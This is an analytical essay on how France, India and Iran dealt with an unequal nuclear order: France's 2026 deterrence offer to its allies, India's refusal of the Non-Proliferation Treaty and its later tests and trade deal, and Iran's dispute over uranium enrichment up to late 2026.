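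France now offers its allies a nuclear arrangement in which it would be the senior party. In March 2025, President Emmanuel Macron opened a debate on whether French nuclear weapons should protect European allies, and said that the decision to use them would always remain with the French president. A year later, in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026), he announced a policy of "forward deterrence". France would enlarge its arsenal, in what CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* describes as the first increase in warheads since 1992. Allies could take part in French nuclear exercises, and French strategic aircraft might deploy temporarily to their territory.

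Macron ruled out sharing the final decision, its planning or its execution. France alone would define its vital interests, and it would give no guarantee in the strict sense. He argued that a rigid promise would lower the threshold for nuclear war and make France more predictable to its enemies. De Gaulle had cited the same kind of uncertainty about when the Americans would use their weapons as a reason not to rely on them.

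Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark nevertheless agreed to take part, and by October there were ten partners, according to EconoTimes' *France Expands Nuclear Deterrence Initiative to 10 European Partners* (2026). In July a German air base temporarily hosted a French nuclear-capable Rafale jet, according to Höller's *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe* (2026). In November France and Sweden held an exercise that used no actual nuclear weapons, according to Ruitenberg's *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise* (2026).

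The offer is also meant to keep these allies from building their own bombs. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) lists this among the offer's aims, and Kennedy had given the same aim for the Nassau proposal. Most of the partners have no nuclear weapons to place under French control, and Macron presented the policy as an addition to NATO's nuclear mission. The partners can accept a vague French promise more easily while the American one remains. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe’s Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that the French policy can succeed only if NATO's nuclear protection continues.

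## India: refusing the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Unlike China and France, India had not tested a bomb in time to join the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state. Signing in 1968 would have meant promising not to build a weapon while China, which had defeated it in a war six years earlier, kept its own. India abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, and it has never signed. Its decision is as close to a plain refusal of second place as any in this group. The Indian government had spent months asking the superpowers for protection before it refused, so its papers show what it wanted as well as what it turned down.

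### China's bomb and the Indian debate

Homi Bhabha, India's leading nuclear scientist, wanted the ability to make a bomb long before China had one. Weiss (2010), in *India and the NPT*, recounts that in 1960 the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, asked Bhabha how long a bomb would take. Bhabha estimated a year, and Nehru told him not to start until told to. In 1956, when governments were drafting the IAEA's statute, Bhabha had warned of a world divided into atomic "haves" and "have-nots". He had also helped defeat an American proposal that would have let the agency limit each country's plutonium. India was therefore objecting to discrimination twelve years before the NPT, but Bhabha also wanted to keep the material for a bomb.

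After China defeated India in 1962, the Hindu nationalist Jana Sangh became the first Indian party to call for nuclear weapons. China's test of October 1964 brought the demand into the mainstream. Bhabha argued on the radio for a deterrent, and parliament spent two days debating a Jana Sangh motion to build one. Lal Bahadur Shastri, who had succeeded Nehru that year, publicly opposed nuclear weapons but accepted a compromise Bhabha proposed. Scientists would work towards a "peaceful nuclear explosive", supposedly for jobs such as excavation. Such a device is physically a bomb, so the work shortened the time India would need to build a weapon while allowing Shastri to put off the decision.

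Many officials thought a bomb would take money from economic development and add little to India's defence. The Australian diplomat Plimsoll reported in *Savingram from Plimsoll to Department of External Affairs* that India hoped both superpowers would actively support it against a Chinese attack, or at least that Moscow would not help China. China's nuclear test and Khrushchev's fall from power, in the same week, made that hope look less secure.

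### The search for a guarantee

In response to the Chinese test, President Johnson promised nations that did not seek nuclear weapons "strong support" against nuclear blackmail. India wanted a more definite promise, and it wanted one from Moscow too, because it belonged to neither superpower's alliance. L. K. Jha, the secretary to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, went to Moscow in February 1967. In April he returned there and also visited Paris, Washington and London.

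In *Telegram from L.K. Jha, 'Nuclear Security'*, Jha (1967) reported asking the State Department for a guarantee against nuclear blackmail as well as nuclear attack, from at least the United States and the Soviet Union. He wanted the guarantors to begin acting as soon as a threat was developing. If an attack came, they should respond at once and go to the Security Council afterwards, whatever the merits of the dispute that had led to it.

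Moscow had already sent India a draft declaration and improved it after India objected. In the new version, Moscow accepted that help should not have to wait for a Security Council debate. But it stated only that the permanent members with nuclear weapons "will have to act immediately", without committing the Soviet Union itself. It also added a mention of the NPT. Washington had a two-year-old draft of a UN resolution that did not specify what the nuclear powers would do. Jha combined the two texts and added a promise that the United States would "counter and nullify" any nuclear threat or attack against a state without such weapons.

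Soviet officials rejected Jha's draft without giving specific objections. The Americans sent no written reply, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk explained that the administration did not want a commitment that would need new Senate approval. Jha held similar talks in London but thought the outcome depended on the superpowers. In September, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that American officials had persuaded India's deputy prime minister, Morarji Desai, that a joint guarantee was impractical because Moscow had refused. Dawn had reason to welcome such news, but its report agrees with Jha's account.

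India's refusal to join an alliance made a strong promise harder to get. P. N. Haksar, who was taking over from Jha as Gandhi's main adviser, explained the purpose of the mission in a briefing for parliament, *Draft Reply to Starred Question No. 341 on L.K. Jha* (1967). He wrote that India wanted to make nuclear attacks on non-nuclear states unlawful, as an earlier treaty had done for poison gas, rather than get an assurance for itself alone. Jha was sure that both superpowers would act forcefully if China attacked India in the near future, "guarantee or no guarantee", but he saw that neither would bind itself firmly to defend any country at any time. He also thought that even the strictest legal duty would not be foolproof, because a government could always find an excuse not to act.

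The two sides also differed over what India should give in return. Moscow was the only place where Jha met strong pressure to sign the NPT, and he doubted that the Soviets would stay helpful if India refused. Haksar's briefing stated that India had not offered to sign in exchange for a guarantee and expected considerable difficulty in signing. India therefore never tested the obvious bargain of giving up the bomb in return for protection.

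American officials pressed harder as the treaty neared completion. *On eve of NPT, U.S. knew India would go nuclear* (Varadarajan, 2008) reports from declassified papers that Washington considered India the country most likely to make nuclear weapons soon. The American ambassador, Chester Bowles, thought a trip to Washington by India's top atomic official, Vikram Sarabhai, might help win India's signature. Sarabhai had already met McNamara there during Jha's visit. According to Frontline, he told McNamara that the treaty was "not saleable" in India and hoped the Americans would not suspect India of secretly wanting to build a bomb.

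### Security Council Resolution 255

The nuclear powers eventually made a promise to every state that signed the NPT. On 19 June 1968 the Security Council adopted Resolution 255. In it, the Council recognised that if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons, the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, would have to act immediately under the UN Charter. It welcomed declarations by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain that they would "provide or support immediate assistance" to a victim, but only if the victim belonged to the NPT. It also reaffirmed Article 51 of the Charter, which lets states defend themselves and one another until the Council acts.

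Two months earlier, Azim Husain, India's representative at the disarmament talks in Geneva, had criticised the draft in a top-secret paper for Gandhi, *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'* (1968). He objected that it discriminated against states outside the treaty and added nothing to what the Charter already required. He also warned that a veto could paralyse the Council, that the three powers would remain free to decide whether an attack had taken place and how to respond, and that they made no promise not to use their own nuclear weapons against states that had none. Husain still saw some validity in the three powers' argument that they could go no further and that their mention of Article 51 was a significant commitment.

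India had a seat on the Council that year and abstained, as did Algeria, Brazil, France and Pakistan. The resolution met two of Jha's requests, since it covered threats and both superpowers backed it, but it did not promise that they would act first and consult the Council later. This mattered more after Beijing took over China's seat in 1971, because the country India feared most could then veto the Council's response if it attacked India.

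### What Gandhi's advisers told her in April 1968

Husain's paper of 11 April was mainly about how to present a refusal. He listed four public objections to the treaty and assessed them with unusual candour. A committee of senior officials discussed his advice, and on 20 April Haksar's *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1968) set out what the delegation should say.

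| Public objection | Husain's private view | Haksar's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty does not stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons | A "purely tactical" argument that did not carry much conviction, though India could keep using it to justify its refusal | Give it special emphasis |
| It has no purposeful link with nuclear disarmament | A real weakness, which other states were trying to repair; India could hardly oppose their amendments | Vote for improvements, then explain that they do not go far enough |
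| It would hamper peaceful uses of nuclear energy | Most countries were satisfied. India's basic objection was to the ban on peaceful explosions, but its distinction between these and bombs was "scientifically untenable" | Stress the importance of nuclear energy for development; ask Delhi for instructions if new proposals on explosions appear |
| It imposes inspections only on states without nuclear weapons | Mention it lightly, since pressing the point would only embarrass Moscow | Maintain that safeguards should apply to everyone |

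Husain advised delegates to mention the Chinese threat but not to overplay it. If China appeared to be the main reason for India's refusal, the nuclear powers might remove that reason by offering more assurances. Too much talk of the threat could also frighten the Indian public into demanding a bomb. Husain considered a Chinese nuclear attack unlikely, but he did not want India to vote against Resolution 255, because it might one day offer India some protection even outside the treaty it accompanied.

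This was a marked change of tone. The Press' *A-Bomb Capability Claimed By India* (1967) had reported the foreign minister telling parliament a year earlier that India's own security would be "of paramount importance" in deciding whether to sign the treaty.

Haksar wrote that India should judge the NPT by its own interests, as it had judged the Japanese peace treaty, "which we did not sign as it was unequal and discriminatory". India had stayed out of that treaty in 1951 and made a separate peace with Japan the next year. The comparison gives some support to the view that India refused the NPT on principle, because the unequal terms in 1951 fell on Japan and India had no weapons programme to protect. But India also lost very little by standing on principle in 1951.

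Haksar insisted that refusing to sign the NPT was "not simply a matter of our keeping the so-called options open". He wrote that India had as much right to nuclear weapons as any other state, but that having them was neither necessary nor desirable. He described China as a hostile neighbour that accepted no normal rules of international behaviour, and told the delegation not to mention Pakistan. He also wrote that it was "safe to predict" the disarmament amendments would fall short of what India wanted.

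### Was discrimination the reason?

In *NPT@50* (2020), written for the Indian defence institute IDSA, A. Vinod Kumar argues from these papers that India presented its national interests in idealist language. His best evidence is that Husain was already working from a decision not to sign, and that officials planned to declare any improvement inadequate before they had seen it. A government that objected only to the treaty's unfair terms would have waited to see whether they improved.

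Kumar also infers that India wanted to avoid security guarantees because they would have limited its freedom to build a bomb. This probably goes too far. Jha had asked for guarantees only a year earlier, and Husain explained how India could press for firmer ones if it was still interested. Officials may have given up hope of a guarantee good enough to justify signing, and feared that a mediocre one would make their refusal look unreasonable. Haksar's paper is weaker evidence for either view, because he intended it for the cabinet and was trying to show that the refusal continued India's earlier policies.

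India wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons but did not yet have a plan to build them. Joshi (2017), in *Waiting for the Bomb*, rejects a claim, based on a document wrongly attributed to Haksar, that the government had decided on a full weapons programme by 1968. As late as April 1970, India's Department of Atomic Energy argued against a strategic nuclear force. Signing the treaty would not have closed the option completely, since a foreign ministry official, Nair (1966), had pointed out that it would contain a withdrawal clause. But international inspections would have covered all of India's nuclear material until it withdrew, making secret preparations much harder.

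India could stay undecided partly because others already protected it. The political scientist Andrew Kennedy, in *India's Nuclear Odyssey* (2011), argues that India had implicit support from both superpowers against China in the 1960s and 1970s, which made a bomb less urgent. Jha's private advice fits this argument. In a May 1967 memo that Joshi quotes, he doubted that China would use nuclear weapons even in a full-scale war, since neither superpower could stand by while China subjugated India, and he recommended that India keep its policy of not developing nuclear weapons "for the present". Kennedy's argument also implies that India would have gained little extra protection by signing the treaty, because the superpowers would have defended it anyway for their own reasons.

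Weiss is more critical, and sees a dual strategy in which India worked towards weapons while denouncing other countries for having them. He thinks India's position was probably fixed once it became clear that the treaty's cutoff date would admit China as a nuclear-weapon state and exclude India. If so, the motives of rank and security are almost impossible to separate, because the state that the treaty ranked above India was also its most dangerous enemy. India's refusal also fits Rohan Mukherjee's theory that rising powers fight institutions whose top rank is closed to them. Nobody offered India that rank, so we cannot tell whether it would have signed in return.

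Husain's paper strongly suggests that discrimination was not the whole reason for India's refusal. He thought two of the four objections had little value except as arguments, and he conceded the scientific basis of a third. But the grievance over discrimination was older than the treaty, and it was useful because so many Indians shared it. It did not always lead them to support the bomb. According to a summary in Issues in Science and Technology of George Perkovich's history of the Indian programme, some Indians wanted nuclear weapons for status, while a stronger tradition took pride in India's moral superiority to the powers that had them. Keeping the option to build nuclear weapons without using it satisfied both groups for a time.

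### The 1974 test and the loss of suppliers

India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water, and India had bought both on condition that it use them peacefully. In 1970 American officials had warned that an explosion would violate the terms of sale. India replied that a peaceful explosive was not a weapon, the distinction Husain had called untenable. Raja Ramanna, who helped design the device, admitted in 1997 that it was a bomb.

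The first reactions were mild. France sent congratulations, and Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, avoided condemning India. But Canada ended its nuclear aid, and exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. In 1978 the US Congress passed a law that allowed nuclear exports only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India refused. President Carter approved two more shipments of fuel for the American-built power station at Tarapur, but only one arrived. India found other suppliers until the early 1990s, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule.

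Weiss, a former Senate aide who helped to draft the 1978 law, concludes that the cut-offs significantly slowed India's nuclear power programme and harmed other high-technology industries. The cut-offs did not persuade India to sign the treaty. Even Desai, prime minister from 1977 to 1979, would not sign, although he disliked nuclear weapons. Indian leaders with very different views of the bomb all rejected the treaty, so domestic politics is unlikely to be the main explanation.

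### The test ban and the tests of 1998

India did not test again for 24 years. In 1988 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi proposed a timetable for abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2010. According to Kennedy, the failure of his diplomacy and the decline of Soviet support led India to create an undeclared arsenal in the late 1980s. In 1995 the Indian government still told the International Court of Justice that the use of nuclear weapons was always illegal and that states therefore had no right to make them. The contrast between this argument and the arsenal is the best evidence for Weiss's charge of a double policy.

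That May, the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely, and China tested a bomb four days later. Governments were also negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions. India had proposed an end to testing in 1954 and had co-sponsored the 1993 resolution that called for these negotiations, but in 1996 it rejected the text for lacking a timetable for disarmament. The negotiating conference in Geneva required consensus, so other governments took the treaty to the General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. The test ban still could not take effect without India.

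India had tolerated the NPT for 25 years while it could still test and the treaty had an expiry date. Now the NPT was permanent, and a test ban might prevent India from ever proving that a modern weapon worked. Weiss argues that advocates of the bomb wanted to test before the pressure to sign became too strong to resist. An attempt to make India's restraint permanent had therefore given India a reason to abandon it. This fits Fearon's argument about single, permanent concessions.

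India carried out five nuclear tests in May 1998, two months after a government led by the Bharatiya Janata Party, successor to the Jana Sangh, took office. The party had long wanted a bomb, but Kennedy argues that its victory doesn't fully explain the tests, because India had also lost its external backing. An earlier government had prepared to test in 1995 but stopped under American pressure. India's "struggle for international recognition", as Frey calls it in a book on the country's nuclear policy, was another influence.

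Pakistan tested its own weapons two weeks later. The Security Council urged both countries to join the NPT as non-nuclear states. The United States imposed sanctions but began to loosen them almost immediately, and removed the rest after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The weapons' effect on India's security was less clear. Thakur (2020), in *What Did India Gain by Getting the Bomb?*, points out that they did not stop Pakistan's incursion at Kargil in 1999 or the terrorist attack on Mumbai in 2008.

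### Trade without the treaty

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation. India would separate its civil facilities from its military ones and open the civil ones to inspection. It could then buy reactors and fuel abroad while keeping its weapons and staying outside the NPT. Congress first had to change the law that required safeguards on all of India's facilities. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the group's similar rule, and Congress approved the final agreement a few weeks later.

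Supporters in Washington argued that the agreement capped the Indian weapons programme, because India would close the reactor that had supplied the 1974 test and would face limits on further testing. Weiss disagrees, arguing that India no longer needed that reactor and that imported fuel would let it reserve all its own uranium for weapons. India alone would decide which future facilities to open to inspectors, and its breeder reactors, which can produce large amounts of plutonium, would not be inspected.

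India still did not get everything the five recognised powers have. It remains a non-nuclear state under the NPT, and the leading industrial countries agreed in 2009 to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to the treaty's members. Another test would almost certainly end its nuclear trade. The Arms Control Association's *When Strategic Optimism and Nonproliferation Collide* found that much of the expected trade with the United States had still not happened more than nine years after the 2005 announcement.

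Ganguly (2018) recalls that Americans argued in 2008, and again when India sought to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, over whether India had "had it easy". Three decades of restricted trade did hurt India. But countries such as Japan and West Germany had given up weapons in return for civil nuclear trade, and India eventually obtained that trade without giving up anything comparable. A government that had signed the treaty could reasonably conclude that it had given up too much.

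But few states could copy India. Washington wanted a large democracy as a partner while China's power grew, and India had not broken the treaty because it had never signed it. The suppliers insisted that the exemption was not a precedent, and they were reluctant to extend it to Pakistan or Israel. Weiss nevertheless warned that every concession to a state outside the NPT made it harder to tell Iran, which had joined, that it could not enrich uranium.

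India's experience also made threats of exclusion less credible. The suppliers' rule had no expiry date, yet they waived it for India within twenty years, even though India had not changed its position on the treaty. A state large enough to be worth courting could expect the leading powers to tire of punishing it, if it could endure the punishment until then.

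## Iran: claiming the right to enrich uranium

Iran signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, the year India refused it, and has remained a member, formally accepting the lower of the treaty's two ranks, that of a non-nuclear-weapon state. It objects to a second inequality, a ban on enriching uranium that the treaty does not contain and that other members of the same rank do not face. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons. Iran has at times accepted much tighter limits than theirs, but through two decades of sanctions and two wars it has refused to give up enrichment permanently.

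### The dispute over Article IV

Iran argues that making reactor fuel is a peaceful use of nuclear energy, so the "inalienable right" in Article IV covers enrichment. Tehran also sees enrichment as an issue of national sovereignty, according to *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026). U.S. administrations have usually replied that the treaty never mentions enrichment and so does not grant a right to it.

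The American reply is weaker than it seems, because a state does not need a treaty's permission to do what the treaty does not forbid. In July 1968 William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, told the Senate that enriching uranium for a peaceful programme would not break the ban on weapons as long as it was under safeguards. But the freedom to enrich does not oblige anyone to sell Iran the equipment, and a government can give up that freedom as part of a deal.

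Foster's condition is a problem for Iran. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors then learned that Iran had hidden nuclear work for about 18 years. It had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, and had secretly tested centrifuges with uranium gas at a workshop in Tehran. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and again in June 2025. The second finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites. According to Newsday, Iran had given no technically credible explanation for the traces since 2019, and Western officials suspected that they came from a secret weapons programme.

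It is less clear whether such breaches cancel the right. Article IV makes the right depend on Articles I and II, which deal with weapons, and does not mention Article III, which requires safeguards. A state that hides uranium breaks Article III, but it breaks Article II only if it is trying to make a weapon. Iran can therefore argue that it need only correct its reporting and may keep enriching. Its critics can answer that it did have a weapons programme. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had run one until 2003, and the IAEA found that some related work continued until 2009. It is hard to call secret enrichment peaceful when the same government is studying how to build a warhead. Even so, the treaty does not permanently ban enrichment by a state that breaches it.

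In 2006 the UN Security Council gave opponents of Iranian enrichment a firmer legal basis by ordering Iran to suspend it. UN members must obey such orders even if another treaty gives them the right to do what the order forbids, but a suspension did not settle what Iran could do afterwards. The order lapsed under the 2015 nuclear agreement, which let any other party restore it if Iran seriously violated the agreement. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" procedure in September 2025. Dutch Caribbean News' *IAEA passes resolution demanding nuclear access from Iran; Tehran rejects* reports that snapback revived six resolutions, including the order to halt all enrichment. Iran, Russia and China deny that the procedure was valid. Iran's claim is reasonably strong under the NPT alone, but much weaker if the Council's orders are back in force.

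### The suspension and the European package

In October 2003, with American troops in neighbouring Iraq, Iran promised the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. The two sides soon disagreed about what the suspension covered, because Iran kept making parts for centrifuges. Under the Paris Agreement of November 2004, Iran also stopped making, installing and testing centrifuges, and stopped producing the uranium gas they spin. The Europeans acknowledged in writing that the suspension was voluntary and not a legal obligation.

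The next round of talks was about "objective guarantees" that the programme would stay peaceful. In March 2005 Iran proposed to begin with some 3,000 centrifuges, enrich only to a low level and immediately turn the product into fuel rods, which would make further enrichment harder. The Europeans, supported by Washington, thought only a complete end to enrichment would be a sufficient guarantee.

In August 2005, Britain, France and Germany proposed that Iran make a binding promise to limit its nuclear program to building and running reactors, and to buy the fuel abroad. The promise would have no end date, though the parties would review it after ten years. In return, Iran would get an assured supply of fuel, including a five-year reserve, as well as civil nuclear technology and better trade with Europe. Britain and France would also repeat their existing promises not to use nuclear weapons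 against NPT members that had none.

Iran called the package an insult and restarted its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan within days. The outgoing reformist government had announced the restart before Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a hardliner, became president, so the change of leader does not explain it. The package also did little for Iran's security, because the United States, the enemy Iran feared most, had promised nothing in it.

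### Fuel from abroad

Iran could have run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium. Russia built its reactor at Bushehr, supplied the fuel and agreed to take it back after use. But Iranian officials said foreign suppliers had let the country down before. In the 1970s the shah's government had bought a stake in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and lent it a billion dollars. Iran received no enriched uranium from Eurodif after the 1979 revolution. The United States also stopped fuelling a research reactor it had supplied in Tehran, which makes medical isotopes.

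That reactor was the subject of another offer in October 2009. Iran would send about 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, most of its stock, to Russia and France, and would get back finished fuel for the reactor about a year later. Iranian negotiators agreed in principle, but politicians from rival factions attacked the plan, and the government then insisted on keeping its uranium until the fuel arrived. As in 1946, the two sides disagreed about who should go first. In May 2010 Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to agree to send the same amount to Turkey, but by then Iran's stock had roughly doubled and it was enriching some of its uranium to 20 per cent. Washington pressed ahead with new sanctions.

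### The 2015 agreement

In March 2013, in secret talks in Oman, American negotiators signalled that a final deal might let Iran keep some enrichment. That concession led to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the agreement Iran reached in July 2015 with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany.

For ten years Iran would enrich with only 5,060 of its roughly 19,000 installed centrifuges, using only its oldest model. For 15 years it would enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent uranium-235, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, down from some 10,000, and stop enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. Inspectors would watch its centrifuge production for 20 years and its uranium mills for 25. In exchange, the other parties would lift most sanctions related to the nuclear programme.

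Iran accepted these rules, which no other NPT member lived under, partly because they would end. The parties promised that they would afterwards treat Iran's programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state. Only Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons was meant to be permanent, and Iran had already made that promise in 1968. Larson and Shevchenko's theory of status and Fearon's argument about permanent concessions would both predict that Iran would find temporary limits easier to accept than permanent ones.

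The other reason was that Iran kept working centrifuges. They had almost no economic value, since 5,060 of the old machines could have made only about a twentieth of the fuel Bushehr uses. But they could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about a year, and the Americans had set the limits so that it would take at least that long. Iranian leaders could present the machines as proof that the country had not surrendered. Keeping them also preserved the skills and equipment Iran would need if the deal failed or if it later wanted a bomb.

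Besides the American concession, sanctions or a change of president may have made Iran more willing to compromise. Sanctions had cut its oil exports sharply in 2012, and in June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had led the talks with Europe a decade earlier. But the United States signaled its concession before Rouhani's election, and years of sanctions had not persuaded Iran to accept zero enrichment.

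### The American exit

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. He complained that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover missiles. The expiry dates, which had helped make the deal acceptable to Iran, therefore contributed to the American withdrawal.

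Iran observed the limits for another year and then began to exceed them in steps, several of which followed specific acts by its opponents. It resumed enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and began enriching to 60 per cent that April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. In late 2024, after the IAEA's board condemned it for failing to cooperate, Iran began feeding uranium enriched to 20 per cent into advanced centrifuges at Fordow, instead of the 5 per cent uranium it had planned to use (Fortune, 2024).

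By 13 June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to IAEA figures that Davenport cites. It contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. A bomb needs about 25 kilograms of 90 per cent material, which contains 22.5 kilograms of uranium-235, so Iran had enough for about eleven bombs if it lost nothing in further processing. Little enrichment remained. Natural uranium has about 993 heavier atoms for every seven atoms of uranium-235, and Iran had already removed about 988 of them and needed to remove only four more.

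The American exit was the kind of breach that makes a junior state afraid to disarm. Iran could respond because it had kept its plants. If it had dismantled them in 2015, the exit would have left it with neither sanctions relief nor a way to pressure Washington. But restarting the plants did not get the sanctions lifted, and it gave Israel and the United States a reason to attack.

### Zero enrichment and the June 2025 strikes

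Talks resumed in April 2025 between Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, and the two sides soon sent technical experts. Davenport, quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *What Do 'Expert Level' Talks Signal*, reasoned that Iran would have had no incentive to send experts if Witkoff was demanding an end to enrichment. By May American officials were making that demand in public. *Iran says it will never stop enriching uranium* (Vahdat, 2025) reports Iran's reply that it would never stop and that it was pointless to demand it.

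The IAEA's board found Iran non-compliant for the second time on 12 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. The war lasted 12 days. Iran then suspended full cooperation with the agency and barred inspectors from the bombed sites.

That September, Iran discussed handing over its 60 per cent uranium to avoid the return of UN sanctions. The United States and Europe rejected the offer, according to the Atlantic Council's *Seven things to know about the potential for resumed Iran nuclear negotiations*. Iran International's *Araghchi says Iran will not halt uranium enrichment or negotiate on missiles* reported that in November Araghchi again refused to halt enrichment. By then Iran could not use the right it was defending. DW quoted its atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, as saying that the country heard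 every day that it would be attacked if it touched the damaged plants.

### The talks before the war of 2026

The next serious talks took place in Geneva in February 2026. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) reported that the Americans wanted Iran to dismantle its three main nuclear sites and give its enriched uranium to the United States, under terms that would never expire. Iran refused and offered instead to pause enrichment for some years or to enrich only to 1.5 per cent, which is too low to fuel the Bushehr reactor.

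Davenport, drawing on officials' accounts, describes a fuller proposal that Iran made on 26 February. Iran would pause enrichment for several years, then enrich only as much uranium as its planned research reactors needed, to a maximum of 20 per cent. It would use up to 30 groups of one type of advanced centrifuge, accept broad inspections and not stockpile enriched gas. It also offered to dilute its 60 per cent enriched uranium. Davenport judges that the plan was not restrictive enough to block a path to a bomb effectively, but that it was probably only an opening bid.

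Witkoff told reporters that he had offered free fuel for Iran's research reactors, and that the Iranians called this "an assault on our dignity". He concluded that they only wanted to enrich. Davenport finds the refusal unsurprising, since Trump had abandoned one agreement and joined an attack on Iran during negotiations for another. Supplying the fuel would also have required an agreement that Congress could block. The quotation comes from an American briefing held after the war had started, so it is weaker evidence of Iranian pride than an internal Iranian record would be.

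On 28 February, two days after the Geneva meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) records that the strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that day. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. Three days before the attack, Vice President JD Vance had said there was evidence that Iran was trying to rebuild its nuclear programme, according to Reuters' *VP Vance says US sees evidence Iran is trying to rebuild* (2026). In March the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that Iran had made no effort since the 2025 strikes to rebuild its ability to enrich. The IAEA also saw no organised weapons programme.

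### From a ban to a number of years

A ceasefire began on 8 April, and the two governments met in Islamabad a few days later. Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026) reports that Washington now asked for a 20-year moratorium and that Iran offered a "single digit" number. i24NEWS's *Uranium deadlock* puts the Iranian offer at five years and explains that a suspension would let Tehran say it had not permanently given up its treaty rights. Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) reports that Trump suggested in June that he would accept 15 years.

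The dispute had partly shifted from principle to dates, but it was harder to agree on what to do with the uranium. In May Mojtaba Khamenei ordered that the uranium enriched to 60 per cent stay in the country. The New Arab's *Supreme Leader says enriched uranium must stay in Iran* reported, citing Iranian sources, that top officials believed exporting it would leave Iran more vulnerable to attack.

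### The nuclear terms of the June memorandum

Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war on 17 June, or 18 June by the Chinese news agency Xinhua's dating. Five days before, Iran's official news agency had said that Iran would press in the coming talks for its right to enrich and to keep its enriched material, according to AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*. The text did not grant that right. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) reproduces its nuclear terms:

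- Iran reaffirmed that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons.
- The two governments would agree on a way to deal with the enriched stockpile. At a minimum, Iran would dilute it on site under IAEA supervision.
- They would "discuss the issue of enrichment" and Iran's other nuclear needs as part of a final deal.
- Until then Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no additional forces to the region.

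The version an American official read to reporters has the same terms, according to Axios' *READ* (2026). Iran had therefore not promised to stop enriching permanently or to send its uranium abroad. But Vance said on 18 June that the final deal would bar enrichment and require the stockpile to be destroyed, Iran International (2026) reported.

Under the memorandum, Washington had to begin lifting its naval blockade, allow Iranian oil sales and start releasing frozen money before talks on the final deal could begin. It also promised to work out a plan of at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction, and to end all sanctions on a schedule that the final deal would set. Iran had lost its sanctions relief in 2018, and receiving some concessions before the talks reduced its risk of giving something up and getting nothing back.

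It did not remove that risk. Fighting resumed within about two weeks, after the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The 60 days set aside for negotiation ended on 17 August without a deal. *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (Davenport, 2026) reports that both sides had violated the ceasefire and had spent little time on nuclear questions. Trump then announced a campaign of economic warfare.

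### Positions at the end of 2026

On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). The UK government (2026) noted that the board had delayed this step twice since the June 2025 finding, the first time to give Iran a chance to change course. Iran rejected the legal basis of the vote. The Arms Control Association's *Country Resources* describes action by the Council as unlikely because China and Russia opposed the decision.

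The American position was unclear that autumn. In October Vance called for "meaningful" cuts, and Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) said he might be softening the demand that a final deal stop all enrichment, or might mean only the first measures Washington expected from Iran before the war could end. In November Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and not resume enrichment, according to an unnamed source cited in Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

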